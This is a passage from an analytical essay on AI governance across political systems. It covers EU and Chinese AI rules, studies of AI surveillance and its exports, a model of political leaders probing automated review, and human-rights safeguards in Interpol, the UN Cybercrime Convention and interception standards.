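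"Superficial" also understates what people can gain from rights against companies. Under the Chinese standard, providers must obtain separate consent before training on sensitive personal information. They must also let users keep what they type out of training, ideally within four clicks. These protections matter to people who worry mainly about companies, even if they don't help against the state.

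O'Shaughnessy noticed such overlaps in 2023, when China's rules on generative AI were still a draft. He thought the draft's privacy, transparency and redress provisions could protect millions of people if regulators enforced them properly. He also thought developers could not technically meet its ban on discriminatory content, and that it failed to define "true and accurate" content. In his view, China would have to choose between tight control and rapid deployment. The 2025 standard is a compromise. It requires companies to take measures to reduce errors, and it lets a model pass if up to a tenth of its sampled answers are unsafe. O'Shaughnessy's comparison with democratic principles therefore still holds for company conduct. His complaint that the draft did not cover the government's own AI also still applies, because the standard covers only services to the public.

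### Whether European regulation is about rights

Mei and Sag (2025) raise a more radical objection, that the EU does not belong on the rights-protecting side at all. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* argues that European lawmakers use the language of rights as cover for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. It traces this to Europe's history of fragmented sovereignty and war, which made social cohesion and avoiding conflict more urgent than abstract rights. Mei and Sag mainly dispute the view, which they associate with Anu Bradford, that the EU's approach is fundamentally about rights, and they reject the conclusion that other liberal democracies should therefore copy it.

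If Mei and Sag are right, premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because both the EU and China would want AI controls for stability. But for Mei and Sag, European stability means managing systemic risks, moderating technological disruption and holding together a union of many states, while the first item on China's list of risks is incitement to subvert state power. A government that fears market disruption may need different controls from one that fears organised opposition, even if both call their aim stability. Mei and Sag compare the EU with the United States, in five fields from data privacy to misinformation, so their evidence does not directly show how much the EU resembles China.

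Comparing the instruments gives Mei and Sag's thesis some support. Article 50 repeatedly exempts law enforcement, and the register omits rights assessments for policing and migration. The restrictions on the police are harder to explain, since a government concerned only with order would be unlikely to deny itself tools for predicting crime. Mei and Sag could answer that limits on the police preserve trust in institutions and so serve stability too. But then almost any protection of rights would count as evidence of a concern for stability, and it would be hard to say what could refute the thesis.

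The recent amendments fit neither account neatly. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticizes the Commission in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for relying heavily on discussions with industry, delaying obligations and weakening transparency in the name of simplification. If EDRi is right, the Commission put lower business costs ahead of both rights and risk control. But the amendments also banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, which is easiest to understand as protecting individuals.

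For someone living under these rules, the lawmakers' motives matter less than whether the rules bind the authorities. A ban on predicting a person's crimes from their profile protects that person even if lawmakers passed it mainly to preserve institutional stability. Mei and Sag give good reasons not to infer the purpose of European law from its vocabulary, but a law that restricts public authorities still differs from one that does not cover them.

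### The same subjects in twenty jurisdictions

Two political systems are too few to show why legal designs differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* compares more, including the EU but excluding the United States and China because they host the leading developers. It examines provisions in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have them in all four.

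Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, however. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. The prohibitions concern a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Agreement that governments should "test AI" can therefore conceal disagreement about who must test, what they must look for and what happens if a model fails.

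The survey also suggests that political values are not the only cause of such differences. Four in five of the governing bodies it maps had their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and required incident reports go through channels that governments had built for other purposes. Existing institutions may also explain part of the contrast between the EU and China. The EU built much of its AI Act on product-safety law, so a complaint about a chatbot goes to a market surveillance authority. China gave the job to its internet regulator, which already supervised online content. Political priorities helped shape both institutions, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

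Companies that sell in both markets already have to comply with both sets of rules. The AI Act binds providers that sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The survey reports an argument that this costs companies little, because they can keep the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. It also reports the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive. Registration fits the first view, since a company can fill in two forms about one model. The Chinese content test does not, because a provider whose model fails has to change the model's answers.

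## The same kinds of system under different governments

If a mechanism takes its purpose from the political order that uses it (Premise 2), similar systems should have different effects under different governments.

If a surveillance system increased repression in autocracies but changed little in democracies, that would support premise 2. If it increased repression everywhere, the system itself would seem to have a political tendency. A finding that autocracies buy more of the equipment fits both views, since they might want it for features that its makers designed for repression, or might put a general-purpose tool to repressive use.

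Even a clear difference in a system's effects between autocracies and democracies would not settle whether the system is value-neutral. It could make tracking protesters cheaper in every country, while courts and newspapers kept some governments from doing so. On Klenk's account of affordances, the system would favour repression in all of these countries, but researchers would see the repression only where the restraints were weak.

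### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, compares six systems that governments use for surveillance or for predicting who poses a threat or is committing fraud. The researchers looked for systems that use AI, operate under different kinds of regime and have enough public documentation in English. They count the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel as democracies, and China and Russia as autocracies.

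| System | Country | What it does | A problem in its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read licence plates in over 6,000 cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
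| Lavender | Israel, in Gaza | Identified suspected militants as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China, in Xinjiang | Combines police and civilian data to identify security threats | It targets Uyghurs, partly by their religious practices |
| Sfera | Russia | Lets Moscow metro passengers pay by face | Police used it to detain 141 people for protesting |

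For each system, the researchers collected press investigations, audits, procurement notices and similar documents, mostly in July and August 2025. They used them to describe ten stages in the system's life, from the initial idea to its present state. They then noted every feature that served one of six characteristics of authoritarian rule: coercive capacity, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, control of information, repression before anyone has acted, and the exclusion of particular groups.

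The researchers expected the systems' features to vary a great deal between regimes, but three appeared under both kinds of regime. Flock's cameras, the British vans, IJOP and Sfera all connect to many other databases. The vans, IJOP and Sfera also draw on administrative systems that governments built for other purposes. Lavender and IJOP rely on arbitrary signs of guilt, such as a change in facial expression or changing phones every few months, which is common in a war. The researchers conclude that regime type alone does not explain why AI serves authoritarian ends.

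The researchers also put less emphasis on another difference in their coding, that control of information and repression before anyone has acted appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems. Ahead of large holidays, for instance, Moscow police arrested people who had protested in the past. British police also use facial recognition in public places, but the study records no similar arrests there. This difference favours premise 2, though it depends on how the researchers applied their categories. Their definition of control of information includes invasive surveillance, which could arguably cover a network of plate readers in 6,000 cities.

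The researchers warn that six cases cannot support general conclusions, that the systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and that secrecy leaves large gaps in the evidence, especially about design and testing. The choice of cases is a bigger problem for assessing premise 2. The researchers took their categories of system from an earlier framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism, so it is not very surprising that all six have authoritarian features. They also left the features that restrain a system for future work, and a defender of premise 2 would expect the two kinds of state to differ in those features.

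The study contains some evidence about democratic restraints. Outside evaluators tested both the British and the Dutch systems. Amsterdam's officials abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits for bias, citing data showing that it performed worse than the existing method. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled, but the British and American systems are still expanding. Lavender is a poor test of democratic restraints because the people it targeted lived in Gaza and were not voters in the democracy that used it.

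Flock also complicates Winner's claim that some technologies require a particular form of authority. IJOP is highly centralised, while Flock's cameras belong to many different businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces. Both largely escape oversight, IJOP because the security authorities in Xinjiang face few checks, and Flock because responsibility in the United States is so widely spread that nobody clearly answers for misuse. Officials have also got around state laws on licence-plate data through informal sharing between private owners, local police and federal agencies.

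### Facial recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to tell from a case study of a system what would have happened without it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to work this out for facial recognition in China. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with contracts to supply the technology to police and other security agencies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

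When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been responding to it.

Something else, such as a local economic shock, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that the weather helped cause had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

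Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy more of it where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that normally brings unrest, and found that it brought less where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not clearly reduce it. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people afterwards, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

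The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Also, the weather is close to random, but prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more might have had more capable or harsher officials. Two checks make this explanation less likely. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' career incentives explained the pattern. These checks do not rule out every other difference between prefectures.

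Unrest in these data includes threats, so a stability-protecting government could regard the result as a success. But it also includes protests and demands for material aid, so a critic would say that the police had made it harder for people to complain. All the study's evidence comes from China, so it cannot show how the same software would affect a country whose courts protect protesters.

Political demand appears to shape which products exist. Within two years of winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Some of the new software was for shops and other commercial customers, so not all of it should be treated as a tool of repression. Still, a government that imports such a product may be buying something that firms developed partly for another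 government's police.

### Who buys the technology, and what happens next

The same researchers then studied those exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, and analysed those among the 100 largest economies. They used a standard index of political institutions to separate mature democracies from a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies.

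Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But mature democracies are richer and buy more of most kinds of advanced technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced products, such as robots. By that measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference.

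Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their imports did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and neither did imports from the United States.

The researchers then looked at how the fairness and openness of elections changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The table gives the change associated with one standard deviation more imports in years of high unrest, before they adjusted for other factors. For scale, the election index has a standard deviation of 0.7 across countries.

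| Importing countries | Seller | Change in electoral quality |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | China | −0.56 |
| Mature democracies | China | +0.09 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | United States | −0.67, with a wide margin of error |

The small gain in mature democracies did not hold after adjustment, but the decline elsewhere did, at least for Chinese equipment. As premise 2 would predict, the importer's institutions seem to matter more than the product's country of origin. Beraja and colleagues do not, however, conclude that the equipment damaged elections. A ruler who has decided to tighten control may buy facial recognition and harass the opposition as parts of the same plan. Arms imports from China also rose during unrest, which fits that explanation.

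They also report that one of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five.

Carter and Carter tried more directly to isolate the effect of imported equipment, in work summarised in *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared each country that received equipment with a weighted combination of countries that had not, chosen so that its record before the deal resembled the recipient's. They treated any later gap as the effect of the transfer.

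In autocracies, transfers led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and repression of people for what they posted online. Carter and Carter found none of these effects in democracies. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter's Africa-only version of the research, found similar results for autocracies, which received 81% of the continent's transfers. In African democracies, human rights abuses may have fallen slightly, although that estimate was less consistent.

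This is the best quantitative evidence for premise 2, but a comparison of past records cannot show what a government was planning. If a president orders a network to prepare for a crackdown, the crackdown will look like an effect of the network. Carter and Carter found no similar rise in repression when countries expanded their digital infrastructure in general, so better networks alone are unlikely to be responsible. But governments may still have planned the repression before ordering the networks.

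The democracies in the sample also represent the rights-protecting type poorly. According to CDDRL, Costa Rica is the only one of Huawei's 20 largest recipients that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "Free". The finding that democracies escaped harm therefore rests heavily on countries with mixed records or small contracts, and failing to detect an effect there does not prove there was none.

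The two research teams disagree about what drives demand. Carter and Carter found that Huawei's contracts followed market size, the need for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid, but not regime type. Beraja and colleagues found a strong link with regime type and none with aid. The difference may lie in the products, since every government wants a telephone network but facial recognition for public places has fewer uses. If so, the more specialised a mechanism is for watching people, the less representative its buyers will be of governments worldwide.

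Some exports also include technical staff. Beraja and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reporting that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. If foreign staff help operate a system, researchers are measuring the effect of the whole architecture, including its operators, and cannot easily tell how much the equipment contributed.

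More recent work focuses on African cities. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, describes a report from the Institute of Development Studies that found a chilling effect on journalists and ordinary citizens. China is the largest supplier to all 11 countries, which include Senegal and Mauritius as well as Egypt and Algeria. The group is promising for testing premise 2 because the supplier's nationality could not easily explain differences between the countries. If people in Senegal grew as cautious as people in Egypt, it would suggest that cameras discourage dissent even where institutions are stronger. A finding for the 11 countries together cannot show whether that happened.

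### When the government changes

If a mechanism's purpose depends on who governs, it can change when the government does. Comparisons between countries usually overlook this because they treat each country's institutions as fixed. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that the controls that make official uses of AI accountable can later help a government escape accountability.

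An agency that uses AI to draft decisions checks them by setting thresholds, requiring reasons and keeping records, so that some actions pass and others raise a flag. Peterson calls the boundary between them the "alignment surface". The law leaves many actions in dispute, and a new leader can test that disputed area by submitting an order and rewording it until it passes. In an older bureaucracy, the leader would have had to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

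The danger grows with the number of attempts. Let *q* be the probability that one draft both passes review and stays in force long enough to weaken a check on the government. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* drafts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in 1,000, a leader who can try ten drafts in each of five offices makes 50 attempts and has about a 5% chance of success. With 20 drafts in each of 50 offices, the chance is 63%. Faster appeals that halved *q* would reduce that to 39%. Peterson suspects that real systems are more vulnerable than these calculations imply, because offices often share software and a trick that works in one may work in the others.

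Better procedures also prevent abuse, of course, by making plainly illegal orders easier to detect. Let *F*₀ be the probability that open abuse succeeds, and *p* the probability that abuse within the rules succeeds. Peterson's model combines them as

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)(1 − *p*),

where *F* is the probability that a leader who wants to dismantle democratic checks manages to do so. The numbers in the next table are invented, but they follow the pattern he describes.

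| Review process | Open abuse, *F*₀ | Abuse within the rules, *p* | Either, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, with few records | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Clear rules and good records | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The same automated checks in every office | 8% | 35% | 40% |

Clear rules and good records help a great deal. Once these are in place, making the checks uniform adds little protection against open abuse, since most of it is already visible, but it lets insiders reuse whatever they learn about passing the checks. Peterson distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders see what officials have done, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass, and he does not recommend keeping fewer records. Governments tend to introduce auditability and standardisation together. They could limit the damage from standardisation by restricting how many drafts a political office may test,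 separating the people who review an action from those who carry it out, and reversing unlawful actions quickly.

One objection is that precise rules also shrink the grey area. Peterson accepts that if they shrink it fast enough, the later rise in risk disappears. His paper contains no data, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does make testable predictions. For example, he expects that after a change of government, actions that pass review but remain publicly contested will be more common in agencies where AI handles more of the work and insiders can test drafts repeatedly. He also expects later democratic governments to repair such systems only partly, because rebuilding them is expensive.

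The model concerns democracies, but its lesson also applies more widely to a shared architecture. A rights-protecting state might accept a mechanism because the state's own institutions make the mechanism safe, and premise 2 would support that judgement. But the more a mechanism's purpose depends on the government in power, the less its current purpose reveals about how a later government will use it.

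### American procurement rules before and after January 2025

The rules American federal agencies follow when buying AI show how a new government can redirect existing controls. In 2024, under President Biden, the White House budget office issued memoranda on using AI (M-24-10) and buying it (M-24-18). For systems that could affect people's rights or safety, they required extra safeguards, including steps to find and reduce discrimination.

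The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and replaced both memoranda that April with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memoranda kept much of the earlier system, including requirements that agencies appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and test and assess "high-impact" systems before relying on them, but dropped the specific demands about equity. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to exclude. A further memorandum that December, M-26-04, directed agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

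Both administrations could say they were protecting the public from biased AI, but they disagreed about what bias was, and each used government contracts to make suppliers follow its view. This fits premise 2 well, since a contract clause can enforce either policy. It only partly illustrates Peterson's argument, because the new administration changed the rules openly, as elected governments may, and had no need to get its aims through an inherited review process unnoticed. The episode does show that procedures can outlast the purposes a government wrote them for, and that a supplier or foreign partner who trusted the procedures would have been wrong to assume the purposes would last too.

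### Authoritarian practices and authoritarian states

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), rejects in its title the idea that AI simply moves countries along a spectrum from democracy to autocracy. It also describes the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as repression on a once unimaginable scale. These positions are compatible because a technology can make one government far more repressive without making repression the likely result everywhere.

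Sania, Ziosi and Barez suggest dropping the scale for some purposes. They treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that any state, or even a private company, can adopt. This makes it possible to criticise Flock's weak audits without claiming that the United States is an autocracy. States negotiating over shared controls could also ask whether a particular system lets officials avoid oversight, without first agreeing on which of them are democracies.

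One weakness of this approach is that a list of practices does not measure their severity, so a vague entry in a police log and a programme of mass detention may both count as failures of accountability. Governments would also dispute the list. Russian officials could describe arrests before a holiday as crime prevention. The researchers' answer, that nobody had received due process, relies on a standard that a stability-protecting state may rank below public order.

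Regime type also remains informative. In the quantitative studies, it helped predict who bought surveillance technology during unrest and what happened afterwards. An inspector who looked only at practices would have found a biased algorithm in Amsterdam and arbitrary criteria in Xinjiang. Predicting that Amsterdam would publish its test results and cancel the project would also have required knowing something about the government.

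## Restraints on the operator: fixed or optional

The bias audits of Amsterdam's abandoned welfare-fraud algorithm restrained the officials who ran it and placed no requirements on welfare applicants. If, as premise 4 holds, local settings can accommodate every difference between the two kinds of state, then such an audit is also a local setting, and another government can leave it off.

### The dilemma

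The main objection to premise 4 is a dilemma about safeguards.

1. A control protects people's rights only if something restrains its operator as well as the people it targets.
2. A shared architecture can make such a safeguard fixed, so that no member may turn it off, or optional, so that each member decides.
3. If the safeguard is fixed, a stability-protecting state may refuse to join.
4. If the safeguard is optional, the operators who most need restraint can turn it off, so the architecture as such does not protect rights.

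Therefore any architecture that both kinds of state can share may fail to protect rights.

Most stability-protecting states have courts, auditors and complaint offices, so the argument does not assume that they reject all restraint. But such a state may reject a restraint that could stop its leaders from doing what they think order requires, especially if the leaders cannot dismiss whoever applies it.

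A defender of the shared architecture could accept step 4 but question whether it matters. Road networks do not protect rights either, yet democracies and autocracies build them to much the same standards. A rights-protecting state can also keep its own judges and auditors whatever its neighbours do. This is a good reply for a mechanism that each country runs alone. It is weaker when one member asks another for evidence or an arrest, because one country's safeguards then affect people in the other. It also does not address the risk that a later government will turn the safeguards off.

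Negotiators can try to escape the dilemma by applying safeguards only to requests that cross borders, agreeing on a minimum set of safeguards, giving every member a right to refuse cooperation, or choosing safeguards that rulers want for their own reasons. Police forces under very different governments already share systems that rely on these methods, and how those systems have worked is better evidence than speculation about future AI agreements.

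### Interpol: a fixed rule for a shared channel

Interpol passes police requests among 196 member countries, including China, Russia, Iran and every member of the EU. Its best-known tool is the red notice, a request for police everywhere to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition. Interpol cannot arrest anyone, and each country decides what legal force a notice has on its territory.

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation from any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". It dates from 1956, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL, and Politically Motivated Red Notices* (2026). Article 2 requires police cooperation to respect the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No member can opt out of either rule when it uses Interpol's channels.

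The ban is hard to apply because a politician wanted for embezzlement may be a thief, a victim of persecution, or both. Interpol therefore looks at the context of each request to decide whether the case is *predominantly* political, as the International Bar Association explains. A country's national bureau sends the request to the General Secretariat in Lyon, where a task force created in 2016 checks it before publication. People who think Interpol holds wrongful data about them can apply to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), an internal review body that can order its deletion.

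Interpol does refuse requests. Red Notice Law Journal describes a Bosnian case in which a request failed the Article 3 test. For decades, though, outsiders could see little of how Interpol made such decisions. Its *Repository of Practice* (2024) explains how it applies Articles 2 and 3 to notices. According to Interpol's announcement (2024), this was the first public account of how it judges requests on human rights grounds, as the 2013 edition covered only Article 3.

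The CCF's caseload has grown greatly. According to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026), it considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session, and admissible requests rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024. These figures include requests from people who only want to know whether Interpol has a file on them, so they do not measure abuse. The number would also rise if there were more notices, or more lawyers who knew the procedure.

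There is better evidence of abuse in individual cases. In 2018 Thai police arrested the footballer Hakeem al-Araibi on a red notice from Bahrain, although Australia had recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain and Interpol's own policy was against such notices. Interpol soon withdrew the notice, but deleting a notice does not free the person detained, and al-Araibi spent 76 days in detention. In a draft resolution, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE, 2017) had already complained that some member states had abused the system in a number of cases. More recently, *CCF launches new online portal* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that UN experts have examined Nicaragua's alleged use of Interpol channels against people living abroad.

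The review procedure also has serious weaknesses. The International Bar Association points out that applicants cannot give testimony, cross-examine anyone or compel the other side to disclose documents, and that they sometimes wait years for a decision they cannot appeal. Interpol's General Assembly changed both the CCF's statute and the rules on processing data in November 2025 (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, 2026). Three months later, the European Criminal Bar Association was still proposing reforms and reporting significant public concern about abuse (*Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems*, 2026).

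Interpol's safeguard is fixed, and stability-protecting states joined anyway. This is strong evidence against step 3 of the dilemma, at least for a safeguard of this scope. Article 3 does little to restrict such a government at home. If Interpol deletes a notice against a dissident, the government can still try the dissident in absentia, cancel their passport and question their relatives. In return for accepting the rule, it gets help from police in 195 other countries against ordinary criminals.

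That bargain leaves people inside the country with no extra protection. It also depends on Interpol's control of the shared channel. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol stopped Russia from sending requests directly to other members and made it send them to Lyon first to be checked. A body that ran an international database of AI incidents could restrict a member's access in the same way. Nobody could restrict a government's use of a content filter that it had copied onto its own servers.

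### The UN Convention against Cybercrime: a right to refuse

The UN Convention against Cybercrime goes further into domestic policing. Russia proposed it in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, according to Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 2024.

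The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (text in Council of the European Union, 2025) requires every member to give its authorities the power to collect data in real time on who is communicating with whom and, for serious crimes, to intercept what they say. Members must also help one another obtain electronic evidence of any serious crime, which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involves a computer.

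The protections for individuals leave a good deal to each state.

| Article | Protection | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | States must apply the treaty consistently with their human rights obligations, and nothing in it permits the suppression of freedoms such as expression and assembly | Which further human rights treaties to join |
| 24 | Investigative powers must have safeguards in domestic law and respect proportionality | When judicial review or another safeguard is "appropriate" |
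| 36 | No state has to send personal data if its data protection law forbids it | How strict that law is |
| 40(8) | A state may refuse help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law | Whether to help anyway |
| 40(21) | A state may refuse help that would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests | What counts as harm |
| 40(22) | A state need not help if it has substantial grounds to think the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin | Whether to help anyway |

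The Article 40 clauses in the table apply when two states have no legal assistance treaty with each other. If they have one, its terms normally apply instead.

Suppose a country punishes insults to its president with up to five years in prison, and a journalist's messages are on a server in another country. The first country can ask the second to preserve the messages for at least 60 days, and then ask for copies. If the second country protects critics, it can refuse because insulting a president is not a crime under its law or because the request is political, but it must give reasons. If it also punishes such insults, it may well hand the messages over, and the first country can ask it to keep the request secret. The journalist could appeal to Article 6, but only after learning of the request and finding a court willing to hear the case. The right to refuse belongs to governments, so it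 protects people only if their data is in a country that wants to protect them.

Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), from nineteen rights groups, urges states not to sign the treaty. It warns that many countries punish criticism of the government, peaceful protest and same-sex relationships severely enough for them to count as serious crimes, and objects that the treaty has no procedure for suspending a state that systematically violates rights. The groups want states that do join to require that the conduct be a crime in both countries before they cooperate with a request, and to publish how many requests they receive and refuse. That requirement would make an optional safeguard firm, but only in the states that chose to adopt it.

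The groups also complain that principles such as proportionality do not explicitly apply to the whole treaty. Article 24 does require proportionality for all the investigative powers, including when a state uses them on another state's behalf, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. Enforcement is the more serious problem. Just Security notes that the treaty has no mechanism to monitor whether members comply with human rights law, and the independent review that Article 24 mentions is domestic.

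Supporters answer that cooperation with difficult partners is the point of a global treaty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the treaty creates a basis for cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members. It says the treaty gives states "unprecedented grounds to refuse cooperating" where cooperation would lead to human rights violations. It also regards the safeguards as part of the treaty's object and purpose, so no state could lawfully exempt itself from them through a reservation (a statement that it does not accept a particular clause). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2307* (2025) adds that signing early gives the EU a voice in how others apply the treaty.

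Some of this is persuasive, because a European country can lawfully refuse an abusive request, and without any treaty it would have no agreed channel for legitimate ones. But "unprecedented" is an exaggeration, because the Budapest Convention also lets a state refuse on grounds of political persecution, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* points out. The Commission also says limiting cooperation to serious crimes helps keep it proportionate, but each government sets its own sentences and can bring an offence within the treaty by raising the maximum to four years.

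The negotiations tested whether stability-protecting states would accept fixed safeguards. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran called for votes at the final session to remove several human rights provisions and lost every one. AFP reported that Russia, India, North Korea, Venezuela and Libya were among 23 states that voted to delete the clause in Article 6 against suppressing freedoms. All five, and Iran, have since signed the treaty with the clause still in it. They may have concluded that the clause would not restrain them much because the other safeguards defer so far to domestic law.

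According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries had signed the convention and three had ratified it by 4 December 2026. The signatories include China and Russia as well as the United Kingdom, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, so no one has yet made or refused a request under it, and its safeguards are untested.

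The three countries that have ratified the treaty are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. Their statements, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, contain no reservation to Articles 6 or 24. Qatar rejects the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Islamic law and its social values. Viet Nam declares that the treaty is not self-executing, which generally means that people cannot rely on it in court until domestic law gives effect to it. A government can therefore make no reservation to the treaty's safeguards and still control what they mean in practice.

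The treaty's general commitment to human rights is fixed, but most of what would give that commitment force is optional. As a result, many states could sign, but the treaty guarantees much less than its wording suggests.

Russia's attitude to the older Budapest Convention suggests that stability-protecting states sometimes stay out of a treaty for reasons other than its safeguards. Russia helped to prepare the convention but never signed it. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of its committee, says this was because Russian officials misread one article as an infringement of their country's sovereignty. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, and Russia is not among them. A government that fears foreign access to its data may have the same objection as one that fears a foreign lock on its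 chips, and that objection has little to do with individual rights.

Some governments want to extend the UN treaty before it has been used. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and would add electronic surveillance powers. The EU wants evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences, and wants any new ones to be narrow. Negotiators have also failed to agree on how far rights groups may take part in meetings of the treaty's members. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, making it hard to present evidence that a member was abusing the treaty.

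The dispute shows a weakness in any minimum core. Negotiators judge whether safeguards are enough for the powers and offences under negotiation. If members later add an offence such as spreading false information, the old safeguards must protect many more people, including journalists who make mistakes and critics whom a government calls liars.

### Lawful interception: safeguards left to each country

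The interception standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, leaves safeguards to local law, as 3GPP's does. It sets out how a phone company should deliver intercepted communications to the police, with separate channels for the order to begin a tap, data about the call (such as numbers and times), and the call itself. It requires an authorisation but does not specify who must give it.

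The standard leaves restraints on the operator almost entirely optional, and it has worked well as a way of sharing technology. Manufacturers can sell similar equipment to many countries, whose police receive data in a format they can use. But the standard does not protect people in countries where police can tap phones without a judge's approval.

Before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) declined to write standards for interception, its leaders asked members whether it would be better for the IETF to write them, so that it could make interception as secure as possible and, where regulations allowed, "ensure a reliable audit capability". The engineers could have tried to build a safeguard into the mechanism. The debate lasted four months and produced thousands of messages, according to a *Wired* report in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*.

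The IETF (2000) explained its refusal in the policy document RFC 2804. It reasoned that its standards serve many countries whose wiretapping laws vary widely, and that a body with authority in a single jurisdiction could better handle those laws. It also thought that users were best served if the security of their connections was as well understood as possible, and that designing a system to let third parties listen in makes it more complicated and harder to secure. An engineer could accept these reasons whether or not they approved of wiretapping.

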